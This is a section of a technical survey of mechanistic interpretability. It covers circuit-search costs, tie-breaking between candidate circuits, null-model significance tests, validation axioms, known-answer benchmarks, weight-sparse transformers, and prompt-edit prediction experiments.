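### What testing sets costs

The table assumes that a researcher tests each set of parts on 1,000 prompts and can make 1,000 runs of the model per second.

| Sets to test | Number of sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All subsets of 12 neurons | 4,096 | 68 minutes |
| All pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads | 10,296 | 2.9 hours |
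| All triples of those heads | 487,344 | 5.6 days |
| All subsets of 30 neurons | about 1.07 billion | 34 years |

Researchers can test a random sample of subsets instead of every subset if the question is about averages or proportions. If ablating each of 300 randomly chosen subsets leaves the behaviour intact, they can be 95% confident that ablation would destroy it for fewer than about 1% of subsets. But that 1% may include the one pair of heads that matters. In a model with about 10,000 pairs of heads, a random sample of 300 pairs has only a 3% chance of including any particular pair.

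A greedy search removes one component at a time, always choosing the one whose removal now does the most damage. Choosing ten heads out of 144 this way takes 1,395 tests, instead of the trillions needed to test every set of ten. A search of this kind exposed the large gap between the IOI circuit and the full model. Finding a damaging set proves that one exists, but the search can also miss one. If two heads duplicate each other, removing either alone has no effect, so the search may never select either. If the researcher already knows one of the two, testing it with every possible partner takes only 143 tests.

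Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) point out that researchers have been designing shortcuts for circuit discovery without understanding how hard the underlying problems are. Until researchers understand this, anyone who reports finding no rival realiser should describe how they searched.

### Breaking a tie between two circuits

A series of posts on the forum LessWrong, "Which Circuit is it?", follows much of this procedure on a network small enough to check completely. In *How far can observation take us*, the experimenters trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, adding random noise to the inputs during training. They then listed every subcircuit, meaning every choice of neurons and connections to keep. Several gave the right answer on all four inputs. The two leading candidates, numbers 34 and 44, kept different sets of neurons.

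Outputs alone could not distinguish circuit 34 from circuit 44. With noisy inputs, the answers of both began to differ from the full network's. Circuit 34 matched slightly more of the network's answers, although circuit 44 seemed to follow the network's raw output more closely when both inputs were near 0. Inputs far outside the training range, such as 10 in place of 1, did not distinguish the circuits either. In a second network, trained almost without noise, one circuit did better with noisy inputs and another with distant inputs, so the ranking depended on the test.

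The experimenters next altered individual neurons. When they gave neurons inside the circuits values from the normal range, circuit 34 followed the full network slightly more closely. When they used extreme values instead, most circuits passed, so the test was uninformative. This is probably because the neurons' activation function flattens at extreme values, which hides any difference in structure. Changing neurons outside the circuits had little effect within the normal range, and every circuit failed with extreme values.

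The clearest result came from patching each circuit as a single component, or patching everything around it, between a clean and a corrupted run. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports four scores.

| Score | What the experimenters patched | What should happen if the circuit is right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean circuit into corrupted run | The clean output returns | Several circuits tied |
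| Necessity | Corrupted circuit into clean run | The clean output disappears | Several circuits tied |
| Completeness | Clean surroundings into corrupted run | The clean output does not return | Circuit 34 alone scored highest |
| Independence | Corrupted surroundings into clean run | The clean output remains | Circuit 34 alone scored highest |

Tests of sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with corrupted surroundings. In ordinary patching, a sufficiency test fixes the circuit's activations so that nothing outside the circuit can alter them, while an independence test fixes the surroundings and lets the circuit recompute, so corrupted signals can enter it. This difference may explain why only the tests on the surroundings distinguished between the candidates.

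The tie was only partly broken. Circuit 34 has several versions with the same neurons but different connections, and all of them scored the same. The experimenters can therefore report a best set of neurons, but not a best set of connections. They also did not ask which logic gates the neurons compute, so rival readings of a single circuit, like the two readings of neurons P and Q, would remain. Because the experiment used one network with four hidden neurons, it shows that testing a circuit's surroundings can reveal what testing the circuit does not, but it doesn't show how often this will happen.

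### Would a random network have passed too?

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with null models into a statistical test. The researcher first scores the explanation found in the trained network, for example by a circuit's faithfulness. Call this score $T_{\text{obs}}$. The researcher then makes $B$ null networks, applies the same method to each, and records the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value, which estimates how often random computation would score at least as well, is

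$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + (\text{number of } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}})}{B + 1}$$

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one of them matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to probes trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer, but in no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on 20 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and that can be enough for a probe. Probes for parts of speech did beat the random copies in the middle layers, so the test does not reject every probe result.

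The choice of null model determines what a positive result means. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered. For a probe that predicted the coordinates of places, Méloux and colleagues randomised the transformer layers but kept the trained word embeddings, which tests what the trained layers add. Other options are to shuffle the labels or apply a random rotation to the representations. For circuits, *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* had already proposed statistical tests in 2024.

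Beating a random network is, in the words of Méloux and colleagues, "a very low bar". Two rival explanations that both depend on what the network learned will both clear it. To find out whether the evidence can choose between them, the researcher has to specify three things: the causal questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and how to measure error. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

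$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

where $q$ is a question such as "what is the output after this swap?" and $D$ measures the disagreement. If several explanations share the lowest error, the task does not identify one of them. All the versions of circuit 34 are in this position, so a report of the result should include all of them.

### Are the intermediate steps right?

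An explanation can predict every output of a network and still misdescribe the intermediate steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms to detect such errors. They treat an explanation as a program with one step for each stage of the network. One function translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates them back.

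| | Compare internal states | Put the program's result into the network and compare outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All steps up to a given point | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

The second row is there because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chain contains an error 40% of the time. For each condition, Palumbo and colleagues count failures on test inputs and report the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

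Palumbo and colleagues applied this to a small transformer that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. Each input is a list of ten conditions of the form "A or B", and the model must decide whether some assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies them all. There are 32 possible assignments. The first part of the network reads the conditions. In the second part, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. They compared two accounts of these neurons. The simpler account lists the assignments that switch each neuron on, any one of which is enough. The other uses decision trees, which allow some assignments to make a neuron less active.

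| Account of the neurons | Formulas with a wrong internal state | Formulas whose answer changed after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

A researcher who looked only at the outputs would choose the simple lists, even though they describe the neurons less accurately. The cause is a form of redundancy in the last step, which works like an OR gate. One strongly active neuron is enough to make the model answer "satisfiable", so an error about one neuron often doesn't change the output when another is active. Palumbo and colleagues make the same criticism of interchange intervention accuracy.

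The axioms also leave some questions unsettled. To put the program's result back into the network, Palumbo and colleagues gave each active neuron a value of 2, although they had counted it as active above 0.5. Without this amplification, the answer changed on 13.5% of formulas for the simple lists and 24.9% for the decision trees. The outcome also depends on which states are counted as the same. In a model of modular addition, a published explanation matched perfectly when they treated states with the same later effects as equal, but one intermediate step failed on every input when they instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place. Palumbo and colleagues regard the four conditions as necessary for a valid explanation, but perhaps not sufficient.

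### Networks with known answers

A method for finding circuits can be wrong, and the most direct check is to try it on a case where the answer is known. The benchmark *MIB* does this for part of its evaluation and uses carefully chosen source prompts for the rest. One of its tasks is a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object. Suppose the right answer in the base prompt is the fourth option, labelled D, and the right answer in the source prompt is the second of four options labelled Q, R, S and T. If the patched state holds the answer's position, the model should now answer B. If it holds the letter, the model should answer R. In the best layer of Gemma-2 2B, DAS reached an IIA of 96% for position and 100% for the letter, so the model appears to use both.

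The same benchmark shows that such tests can fail. No method exceeded 66% for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1 8B, and results for Gemma-2 2B were at chance. These models may not compute a separate carry, or they may store it in a form the methods cannot isolate.

MIB also includes a network trained to perform the IOI task through a circuit the researchers chose beforehand. They measured how often each method ranked a real edge of that circuit above an edge outside it. The best method, a version of EAP-IG, did so 81% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores. Exact patching of one edge at a time scored only 28%, even though it had produced the most faithful circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that measuring edges separately may not predict what happens when many change together.

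Testing a method on a model whose mechanism is already known can also expose subtler failures. Cross-layer transcoders are auxiliary networks that imitate a model's MLP layers with sparse features, and researchers use them to trace circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model that computes logical functions, these transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step connections. The resulting explanation matches the model's behaviour but omits the intermediate steps.

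Such toy networks may be too unlike language models. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a model between the two, with five layers and trained on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time, which gives each neuron a specialised and usually recognisable role. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability of "eat". With those 11 set to zero, the rest of the model still gave "eat" a fifth of its original probability, so the circuit was incomplete even though the neurons' roles were usually recognisable.

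### Do results from simpler networks carry over?

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to find by training models on Python code with most weights forced to be exactly zero. In the sparsest model, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. One model needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections to decide whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. Replacing the activations outside a circuit with their averages preserved performance on the task, while replacing those inside it severely reduced performance.

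The best evidence for one of these circuits came from predicted failures. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets where a flat list needs one. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and produces a second closing bracket if the average is high enough. If the model works this way, extra text should dilute the signal. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. As predicted, the complete model failed to close long nested lists correctly. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite error, a second closing bracket on a flat list. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists. This suggests that they may compute something similar, although a different mechanism could have the same weakness.

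*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, shows how much the results still depend on the search for circuits. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the same pruning method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes, with accuracy above 95%, for a nonsense task in which the model had to follow male names with "is" and female names with "when". The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Some nodes also played a different role in the pruned model than in the original.

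One experiment there is a clear example of badly chosen inputs. The model had to complete sentences about two people with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. The pruning data contained only pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could succeed by detecting the second person's gender and choosing the other pronoun. In 77 of 100 runs, the search found a circuit with the required accuracy. On sentences with two people of the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model averaged 0.81. Those circuits had passed on the original data by using a rule that the model cannot have been relying on.

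This replication set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, so it does not refute the particular circuits they found. Its author concludes that the flaw is in the pruning method, not in sparse training. A commenter on the post suggests removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside a circuit instead of all of them at once. If the test always removes the same nodes together, a search can pass it by leaving out nodes whose effects cancel, but passing is much harder when the test removes many different subsets.

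Gao and colleagues linked sparse and dense models directly by training a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These two hand-picked cases show that the dense model responds to the translated signal, but not that it has the same circuit.

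Sparse training discourages the use of more neurons than a concept requires, so it probably removes some of the redundancy that makes ablation unreliable in ordinary models. A test that works in a sparse model may therefore miss a backup in a dense one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be understood individually, far more than in dense models. Researchers also cannot simply replace dense models with sparse ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power for the same ability, and Barez and colleagues report that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still a challenge in late 2026.

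### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

Nobody knows the true circuit of a large model in ordinary use, but anyone who can run the model can check a prediction about its behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, an automated system built on this idea. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because some parameter names were misleading. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

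Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test interpretability tools. A second agent read the transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also query a tool that reads the model's activations five times, such as a sparse autoencoder or a system that describes activations in words. None of the three tools tested improved the predictions. Their outputs usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

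The tools only read activations, so this is not evidence against activation patching. If anything, it supports intervening. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such readings as suggestive, and verifying them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and that the tools may be more useful for sophisticated ones.

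CHIVE leaves open whether explanations found by patching would do better. A researcher could test them in the same way, and a patching result that did not help anyone predict the effect of a changed prompt would be of doubtful use as an explanation of behaviour. But successful predictions would not identify the realiser. Editing a prompt shows which part of the input matters, and two circuits that respond to that part in the same way will lead to the same prediction, so distinguishing them requires an intervention inside the model.
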